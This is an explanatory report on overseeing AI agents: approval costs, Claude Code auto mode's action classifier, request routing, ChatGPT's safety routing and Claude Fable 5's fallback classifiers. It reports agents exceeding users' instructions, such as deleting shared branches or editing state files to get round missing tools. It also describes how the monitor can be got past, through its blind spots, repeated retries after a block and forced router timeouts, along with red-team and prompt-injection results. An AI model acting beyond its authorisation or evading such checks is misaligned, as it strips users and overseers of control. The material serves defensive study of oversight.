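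With a catch rate of 59.6%, asking for approval would be worthwhile in the $5,000 example once *p* exceeded 0.03%. But some approvals in this study were not mistakes. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

The simple cost rule leaves out the small risk that each question will block useful work. Participants in the study who decided on every action let 94.1% of the required ones run, so they wrongly stopped about one in 17. A deployer should add this risk to *A*.

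### How auto mode reviews actions

Claude Code used to ask its user before most file edits and commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which a second model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. The software first sorts each action into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that only read, and specific actions that the user has approved in advance | They run |
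| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | They run, because the developer can review and undo them through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | A classifier reviews them |

Fixed rules take priority, so the software still blocks or asks about any action the user has told it to. But auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

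The classifier here is a language model that judges whether the user authorised an action. It compares the action with more than twenty default rules on what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. In the example at the start of this section, it should block the deletion of shared branches because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to reverse. It should also stop an agent told to "cancel my job" from deleting the job with the most similar name.

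The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages because they could contain arguments for the action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It also removes tool results, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

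Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it cannot tell whether an agent cancelling job "abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up. The same design would fail as the airline's only check, since whether a cancellation is allowed depends on the booking record, which arrives as a tool result. PolicyGuard's verifier reads tool results for that reason. Auto mode instead checks whether the action stays within what the user wanted.

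### Two stages of review

The classifier works in two stages to save time. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
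| Misses among 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed. If *m*₁ is the filter's miss rate and *m*₂ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the reasoning stage wrongly clears, the combined miss rate is

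*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

For the 52 real cases, the reasoning stage wrongly cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it. It also cleared about 95% of the false alarms. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They are realistic but few, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" has asked for changes to proposed code, but has not agreed to overwriting its history. A verifier at the airline has the same difficulty in deciding what a customer's "yes" covers.

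### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block, so a false block usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and returns the decision to a person. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated job, the software ends the run.

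This reverses the usual order, since the person is asked only when the agent and the classifier have failed to agree. Questions stay rare, but a determined or confused agent gets several attempts first, which help it just as they help a persistent customer facing a verifier. With a 17% miss rate and independent attempts, at least one of three tries would succeed about 43% of the time.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

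In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. To help justify the change, it published a study comparing the classifier with people. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

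The testers rejected 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human approval at this level of attention adds almost nothing to the classifier.

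Testers also became less attentive during a session. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rejection rate did not change. In the $5,000 example, the testers' decline raises the threshold for asking from about 0.12% to 0.4%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a later study of developers who use coding agents, hypothesizes that review weakens as requests accumulate, which fits the testers' results.

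The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command could not damage anything they cared about. Each encountered only one planted command, and some may have assumed that anything in a test environment was safe to run. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and the study did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also sells the product and chose the test. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

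Data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety systems from users who had agreed to share their data. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions.

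### Attacks and ambiguous requests

Anthropic had two outside organisations attack auto mode. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

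Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier stops such attacks, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the permission checks switched off.

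The same test gives better evidence of how much automatic review can help a more vulnerable model. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. All the agents used the testers' browser connection, so the test left out the protections built into the companies' browser products.

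Ambiguous requests caused much more trouble. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, auto mode let 81.0% through. It did badly for two reasons:

- The classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, because they were edits inside the project folder. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state.
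- Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested the version available in April, before the August improvements. The contrast still matters to a deployer, because auto mode stopped most obviously dangerous commands but did poorly when details the user had not stated determined whether an action was acceptable. A short question to the user could supply those details, which a second model can only guess.

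The result also shows a weakness in the three tiers. An edit inside the project folder is easy to undo only if nothing acts on it first. If the edited file controls which servers are running, a tool may delete a server before the developer reviews the change.

### From coding to other apps

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It had already planned to extend the default in Claude Code to business customers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, unless a setting or the type of session changes the default.

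The August measurements cover only Claude Code. Developers usually keep their work under version control, so they can recover from many mistakes, whereas an email or a payment is much harder to undo. Users of the other apps may also word their requests less precisely than developers do, and the tests with ambiguous tasks suggest that the classifier performs worst on vague requests. Anthropic has not published a comparable study of those apps.

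### Careful review of high-stakes changes

None of this evidence shows that a classifier judges actions better than a person who reviews each one carefully. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who already do this. In August it still advised users to check for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It also warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

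The cost rule shows when this extra effort is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed changes to a live system are dangerous, and the classifier misses 17% of those. About 0.17% of the changes it allows are then dangerous, which is the *p* to use for any further question. Suppose also that a careful review costs $10 and catches 90% of these dangerous changes, while a reflexive click costs $1 and catches 5%, roughly the share of auto mode's misses that the testers caught. With these invented costs, careful review pays when a mistake would cost more than about $6,500, and the click pays only above about $11,600. If a mistake would cost $100,000, careful review would save about $145 per change on average after its own cost, and the click about $8.

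*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes several customers who use auto mode for some work and review the rest themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before sending them. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, but they show experienced users keeping human review for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

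Such a review should also be independent of the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked on a dataset with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

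The trial suggests that a reviewer who reads the agent's case for an action may adopt it without noticing, although it does not show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were reasonable. Auto mode protects its classifier from the same influence by removing the agent's messages. A system could protect human reviewers in a similar way by first showing what the action would change and what the user originally asked for, and offering the agent's explanation only afterwards.

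Deployers can also ask for approval less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, run low-risk actions without asking, and require approval only for risky ones. It also recommends providing ways to undo mistakes, which lowers *H*. If a backup reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from $5,000 to $50, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth interrupting only when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 15%. Most deletions could then run without approval, and reviewers would have more attention for actions that no backup can reverse, such as sending a message to a customer.

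## Routing a request to a tool or an approved answer

Rule checks on tool calls don't stop an agent from falsely promising a refund. A router reduces this risk by acting before the main model writes anything. If a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, the router can send the question to a program that reads the booking, instead of relying on the model to produce the right answer.

The router receives the customer's message and some context, such as the last few messages and whether the customer has signed in. It returns a label, usually with a confidence score. Ordinary code then looks up the label in a table written by the deployer. The airline's table might look like this:

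| Label | Destination |
|---|---|
| Is my ticket refundable? | A function that applies the refund rules to the booking record |
| What would a change cost? | A calculator that takes both fares from the fare database |
| Baggage and check-in rules | A search of the airline's approved policy pages |
| Medical emergency | Fixed text with a phone number |
| Cancel or change a booking | The agent, with its rule checks |
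| None of these, or low confidence | A question asking what the customer needs |

The router can choose the wrong label, but it can only send a request to a destination in the table. A scripted flow, by contrast, calls its tools at fixed steps in the conversation.

### Four ways to build a router

The simplest router is a list of keywords or patterns. A second method compares the message with stored examples. *KumbhDoot* (2026), which describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings, uses about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi, sorted into 26 intents. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new message *q*, the router picks the example

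*k* = argmax*ᵢ* ⟨φ(*q*), *eᵢ*⟩

and uses that example's label. Here φ(*q*) is the list for the message, *eᵢ* is the list for example *i*, and the product in angle brackets is larger when the two are more alike. The router keeps the winning score as its confidence. Before any of this, it checks the message against a list of emergency phrases and sends any match down a separate path that involves no language model.

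A deployer can instead train a classifier if it has many labelled messages; otherwise, it can describe the labels to a small language model and have the model choose one for each message.

| Method | What the deployer supplies | Cost and speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Words and patterns | Almost free, well under a millisecond | Misses other wordings and reacts to words used in another sense |
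| Similarity to examples | Some examples for each label | Cheap, usually milliseconds | Confuses requests on the same topic that need different handling |
| Trained classifier | Many labelled messages, and new ones when the labels change | Cheap to run, usually milliseconds | Forces an unfamiliar request into a familiar label |
| Call to a small model | A description of each label | Roughly $0.10 to $2 per 1,000 requests, often about a second | Varies by model, but many rarely choose "none of these" |

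*GradientSpace* (2025) compared routers that assign prompts to specialised models. Keyword overlap was right 78.5% of the time and took 0.01 milliseconds, while a trained classifier was right 99.4% of the time and took 3.9 milliseconds. Rules can be more accurate than keyword overlap, since *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) found that 128 patterns written by a language model could replace a neural encoder with comparable accuracy on a similar task.

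Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found trained classifiers competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at sorting text by topic or sentiment, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The deployer can also keep a fixed copy of a classifier, whereas a provider may change a hosted model without notice.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that similarity matching can recognise that "why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment" both concern billing, but not whether a request needs a simple lookup or is a complex dispute. At the airline, the destination therefore has to read the booking to tell an eligible refund from the disputed one.

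### Requests that fit no label

The methods differ most on requests that the deployer didn't plan for. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared a trained classifier with a prompted language model. On a standard set of air-travel questions, the classifier was 11.8 percentage points more accurate and about a thousand times faster. On a broader set, the two were about equally accurate overall, but the classifier recognised 58.1% of the requests that fitted no label, compared with 85.6% for the language model.

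*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on contact-centre tasks, including matching each of 762 customer messages with an intent. Nine were decision models, which choose from the allowed answers and give each a probability instead of writing text.

| Model | Correct when an intent fitted | Correct when none fitted | Cost per 1,000 requests |
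|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (decision model) | 92.1% | 21.5% | $0.09 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 (decision model) | 83.3% | 86.8% | $0.20 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 87.5% | 56.9% | $0.29 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 86.4% | 84.7% | $1.73 |

The costs are averages over six classification tasks. JEV looks like the best router for expected requests, but it usually still assigns an intent when a customer asks for something unexpected.

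A confidence threshold helps, but not much with this problem. When JEV gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 97.1% of the time. It made 14 errors at that level, which implies that about 480 of the 762 messages passed the threshold and that it was right on slightly under half of the rest. Sending the rest to a stronger model would therefore make sense, but it would not catch the 14 confident errors, 12 of which assigned an intent to a message that had none. A deployer should test on such messages separately, preferably using real ones, since the messages in this test were synthetic.

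### Tools, approved sources and fixed text

Suppose the customer who booked an economy ticket without insurance 30 hours ago asks, "Can I get my money back if I cancel?" A model that can't see the booking might explain the 24-hour rule correctly but leave the customer to misapply it, or it might say yes. The router sends the question to a function that reads the booking record and returns "not refundable", with the reasons.

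If the rule check on cancellations uses the same function, the airline's answer and its action will agree. If the airline then extends the 24-hour window to 48 hours, one edit to the function updates both the answer and the action, while copies of the rule in a prompt, a help page and a script would each need editing. The model can still misstate the function's result, so the software should insert the verdict and any amount into the reply and let the model write only the text around them.

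The same applies to prices. If moving three passengers from a $189 fare to a $246 fare costs only the difference, the total is 3 × ($246 − $189) = $171. A current model will rarely get this calculation wrong, but it has to look up the fares. A calculator fed from the fare database also records the numbers it used.

Answers to questions about baggage are in documents, not booking records. For these questions, the software can search pages the airline has approved and give the model the best passages to answer from. The main danger is that the search returns a page on a related subject and the model answers from it. Laskar and colleagues gave models a conversation and three help articles and asked which article, if any, answered the customer's question. JEV chose a suitable article in 82.0% of the cases that had one, but when no article was relevant it answered "none" only 45.0% of the time.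 The open model Qwen-3.8-27B scored 80.3% and 76.7% on the same two measures.

Fixed text gives the deployer the most control, because people write and approve it and every customer whose request gets the same label receives the same words. It suits emergencies and legal notices, where an improvised sentence could do harm, but approved text can still be wrong.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, reports that the chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and was refused.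 An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (Two sums in the decision are wrong by C$10 each. By its own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

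Business Law Today calls this a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do, but notes that it is not a court decision.

The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that a language model invented a policy, although people often cite the case as an example of this. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the reply could have been fixed text that an employee wrote. Either way, the airline had published two versions of one rule. Routing bereavement questions to approved text would not have helped if that text was the wrong version. The approved text and the webpage should both take the rule from a single record.

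### How chATLAS routes questions

A system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, combines these destinations. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the roughly 6,000 members of the ATLAS experiment. It answers questions using more than 30,000 documents, many of them internal.

Each question first goes to a router, which is a single call to gpt-oss-20b, an open model that CERN hosts itself. The router chooses among four kinds of request:

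| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| A question about ATLAS or particle physics (the default) | The system searches the documents, and in assistant mode a larger model can write an answer with sources |
| Who holds a certain role | A fixed reply directs the user to the official database of appointments |
| Help with causing serious harm | A fixed reply refuses and mentions CERN's code of conduct |
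| Something unrelated or unclear | A fixed reply explains what the assistant covers or asks for clarification |

The second row follows the same reasoning as the airline's refund function. People change jobs, and an old wiki page may name someone who left years ago. chATLAS doesn't yet query the database, but the database has offered structured access to other software since October 2026, so chATLAS may later look up answers there directly.

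Egan and colleagues argue for routing before the search because it keeps the safety decision independent of the documents returned and avoids searching and writing for requests that the system shouldn't answer. But the router then can't use the documents to work out what an obscure question means. ATLAS members give everyday words such as "track" and "trigger" special meanings, so a router without that context could mistake a valid question for an unrelated one.

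For every decision, the system logs the chosen intent, the model, the prompt version and a confidence score. If users start receiving refusals after a prompt change, the developers can find the affected questions. They could also use logged cases to measure the router's accuracy, since the system's benchmark tests only the search and the answers.

### When a router should fail open

If the call to the router fails, chATLAS fails open and treats the question as an ordinary one. The answer to a question about who holds a role might then give an outdated name, and a dangerous request would reach the main model without this screening. But users must sign in as ATLAS members and the assistant mostly explains documentation, so refusing every question during an outage would probably do more harm.

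In general, let *b* be the share of requests that the router would have sent somewhere other than the default path, *H* the average harm when the default path handles one of them, and *V* the cost of turning a request away. Failing open costs *bH* per request on average and failing closed costs *V*, so failing open is better when

*bH* < *V*.

Suppose 10% of the questions the airline receives are about refunds, and without the router the model answers one in 30 of these wrongly, at a cost of $650 each time. Then *H* is about $22 and *bH* about $2.20. The airline should fail closed if turning a customer away costs less than *bH*, say $1, and fail open if it costs more, say $3.

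The formula assumes that failures are random. If an attacker can cause one, for example by sending a message so long that the router times out, most of the requests that arrive during a failure may be bad ones. Failing open then gives the attacker a way around the router.

The airline can also choose different failure settings for different parts of the system. Its rule check on cancellations should fail closed, so that a broken router can't let a forbidden cancellation through. With that check in place, a router failure could send customers to a restricted service that still answers baggage questions from approved pages but gives only a link and a phone number for refunds.

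### Leaving the choice to the main model

Many agents have no separate router. The main model sees a list of tools and decides whether to call one, ask the customer for more information or explain that it can't help. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests this decision using an existing set of questions that require tools. It keeps 1,295 for which a tool call is correct. It rewrites others to remove a detail that the tool needs, which gives 1,062 where the model should ask for it. In another 1,295, the user wants something related that the available tools can't provide, so the model should decline. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question depends on live data, a database or some other tool.

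In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The models made a call in 92% to 99% of the cases that needed one, but correctly held back in only 2% to 42% of the cases that didn't. The researchers then added an instruction to ask before acting if the request lacked necessary details. The table shows the effect on the larger model in each of the three families.

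| Model | Correct when a call was needed | Correct when it wasn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 67.7% | 37.6% → 79.4% | 69.9% → 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 58.2% | 5.6% → 59.2% | 57.1% → 58.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 35.9% | 41.7% → 87.1% | 69.3% → 59.0% |

The instruction mostly replaced unnecessary calls with unnecessary questions. The overall scores match an average over only the questions that need a call or are missing a detail, so these results are probably weak evidence about declining.

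Training works better than an instruction. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points on When2Call to reach 80.8%, though under a different scoring method.

Larger models may also show less of this bias. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested six models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, as assistants that explain AI predictions. In 23 cases that needed no tool, they scored between 83% and 100%. Kimi scored 100% but had the lowest accuracy on every other measure, so avoiding unnecessary tool calls is not enough by itself.

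Code can prevent some of these errors whatever the model does. Before a booking lookup runs, the code can check that the booking number came from the customer or the customer's account. If it didn't, the code asks the customer for the number.

### Mixed requests, new topics and stale sources

A customer may write, "How many bags can I take on Friday, and please cancel my flight on Sunday." A router that returns only one label will miss one of these requests. A router can instead return several labels, or send any message with more than one request to the agent. *KumbhDoot* estimates complexity from signs such as conjunctions and the number of subject keywords, and uses that estimate, not the intent, to decide whether a more elaborate process should take over. Language models handle mixed requests fairly well. In the healthcare test, the six models got 84% to 96% of 25 such requests completely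 right.

If a router runs only at the start of a conversation and the customer changes topic from baggage to refunds, it will keep sending the refund questions to the baggage pages. A router that runs on every message but receives only that message lacks the context to route "and what about the other one?" It needs the earlier messages, or another model has to rewrite the question first so that it makes sense alone. chATLAS rewrites follow-up questions, but only after routing, so its router could misroute a question such as "who runs it now?" unless it also receives the earlier messages.

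Old context can also mislead a model. In the healthcare test, when the context conflicted with the request, the best model was right 86.7% of the time and the next best 60.0%.

A correct label doesn't help if the source is out of date. A user asked chATLAS how many ATLAS Weeks, the collaboration's regular meetings, had taken place. It answered that there had been two, in 2001 and 2002, because the search had found two old wiki pages. The true number is in the hundreds. The question was plainly about ATLAS, so the default route was right under the router's rules, but the answer was in a calendar system that the assistant couldn't query.

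chATLAS includes only wiki pages that someone has modified in the past five years, and this filter evidently didn't keep the old information out. A recent edit to a page doesn't mean that anyone has checked its facts. For policy pages, the airline could instead name an owner and a review date for each one, and have the router stop using any page whose date has passed. Anything that changes daily, such as a fare or a seat count, should come from the live record.

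## Routing a request to a different model

A router can also choose which language model answers a request. Companies often do this to save money, sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. For safety, the router should send a person in distress to the model that handles such conversations best, and a request for help with a cyberattack to a model that is bad at cyberattacks. In both cases the replacement is a fallback, a more cautious or less capable model that answers when the router rules out the first choice.

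OpenAI's ChatGPT has switched models for people in distress, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches for dangerous requests. Progress in AI can make the first use unnecessary, if a company trains its default model to respond well to distress, but the second becomes more necessary if the default model gets better at hacking.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, for example those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

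Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT switching models in the middle of conversations. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the router judged each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley said the trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

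The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in one user's tests ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about its own personality or awareness, to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". ChatGPT displayed no notice when it switched models.

Many users objected to the switching. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described paying customers' anger at losing the model they had chosen, and Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reported complaints that OpenAI had switched models without their consent. Some users found this patronising. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. As background, it also mentioned US lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had helped a teenager to commit suicide.

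The charge of secrecy is only partly fair, because OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it would override the user's choice of model. But it gave acute distress as its example, then rerouted requests on a wider range of topics without telling users when it did so. A notice on each rerouted answer would have resolved the complaint about disclosure, though not the objection from people who wanted to keep their chosen model.

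Like other guardrails that look for something rare, the router could make mostly unnecessary switches even if it were accurate. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, about 96% of its switches would be mistakes. Each mistake therefore has to do little harm to the user, but for people who were attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold, a sudden change of model was a real loss.

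### Retraining the default model

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version responded to users in distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. ChatGPT therefore began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, the faster of the two, if the user had selected the automatic mode or a model without reasoning. After that, routing no longer changed the model for someone already using GPT-5 Instant, but it still did for someone who had selected GPT-4o.

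In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. It attributed the reductions for psychosis and mania (65%) and for emotional reliance on the chatbot (about 80%) to the model update. The reduction for suicide and self-harm (65%) also reflected other new safeguards, so it may include some effect of routing.

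OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the old and new default models without a router, which isolates the effect of retraining. The table shows the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies, as judged by other language models.

| Test | Model of 15 August | Model of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
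| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the old model's low scores. Those scores don't measure how often the model failed in ordinary use.

Neither document measures routing alone. The nearest evidence comes from clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These reductions are roughly the most that routing could have achieved for someone who had chosen GPT-4o. If the router recognised only 80% of the difficult messages about self-harm, the reduction there would have been about 42% (0.8 × 52%). The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so these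 figures are uncertain.

Retraining doesn't require detecting distress first, but it changes the model for everyone, whereas routing doesn't affect other conversations. The updated model's rate of made-up answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, although the training on distress may not have been the cause.

### What remains of the routing

OpenAI has since removed much of what the safety router was built around. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that free users and those on the cheapest subscription had lost the general router and would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, noted that this raised questions about the sensitive conversations that used to go to a reasoning model. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the clearest case for moving users off a model they had chosen.

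In May 2026, OpenAI described its newer approach in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It had trained ChatGPT to recognise risk that builds up over one or more conversations. OpenAI did not mention routing there, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for sensitive messages.

The newer approach takes earlier conversations into account, because a request that looks ordinary alone can be alarming after what the user wrote the day before. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes improved the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model, by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so it is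 unclear how often ChatGPT still responds badly.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. Anthropic judged that the model could seriously help attackers, so it added classifiers to Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Opus 4.8 also answered when a classifier flagged possible distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train a rival. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

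Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to another model, but the frequency could range from almost every question for a biology student to none for an accountant.

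Technical tests triggered the classifiers more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to a different model on about 8% of tasks. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, cites an analysis that put the share at 20.9% in one of Anthropic's own benchmark runs.

The classifiers also examine the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. The classifiers can fire partway through an answer too.

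Unlike in the Claude apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the developer has asked for a fallback in that request (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Retry buttons and secondary agents often build their own requests and omit this setting. If several agents work together, only the one whose request was flagged moves to the weaker model. A deployer should therefore log which model answered, because it may not be the one the software requested.

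### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on work to develop advanced language models. For this work, Anthropic weakened Fable's own answers, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than switching to another model. It did not notify the user, but it described the restriction in the system card, the technical document that accompanied the launch. Hyrax quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

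After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology and its reasons for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests, and this had let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with those about cybersecurity and biology.

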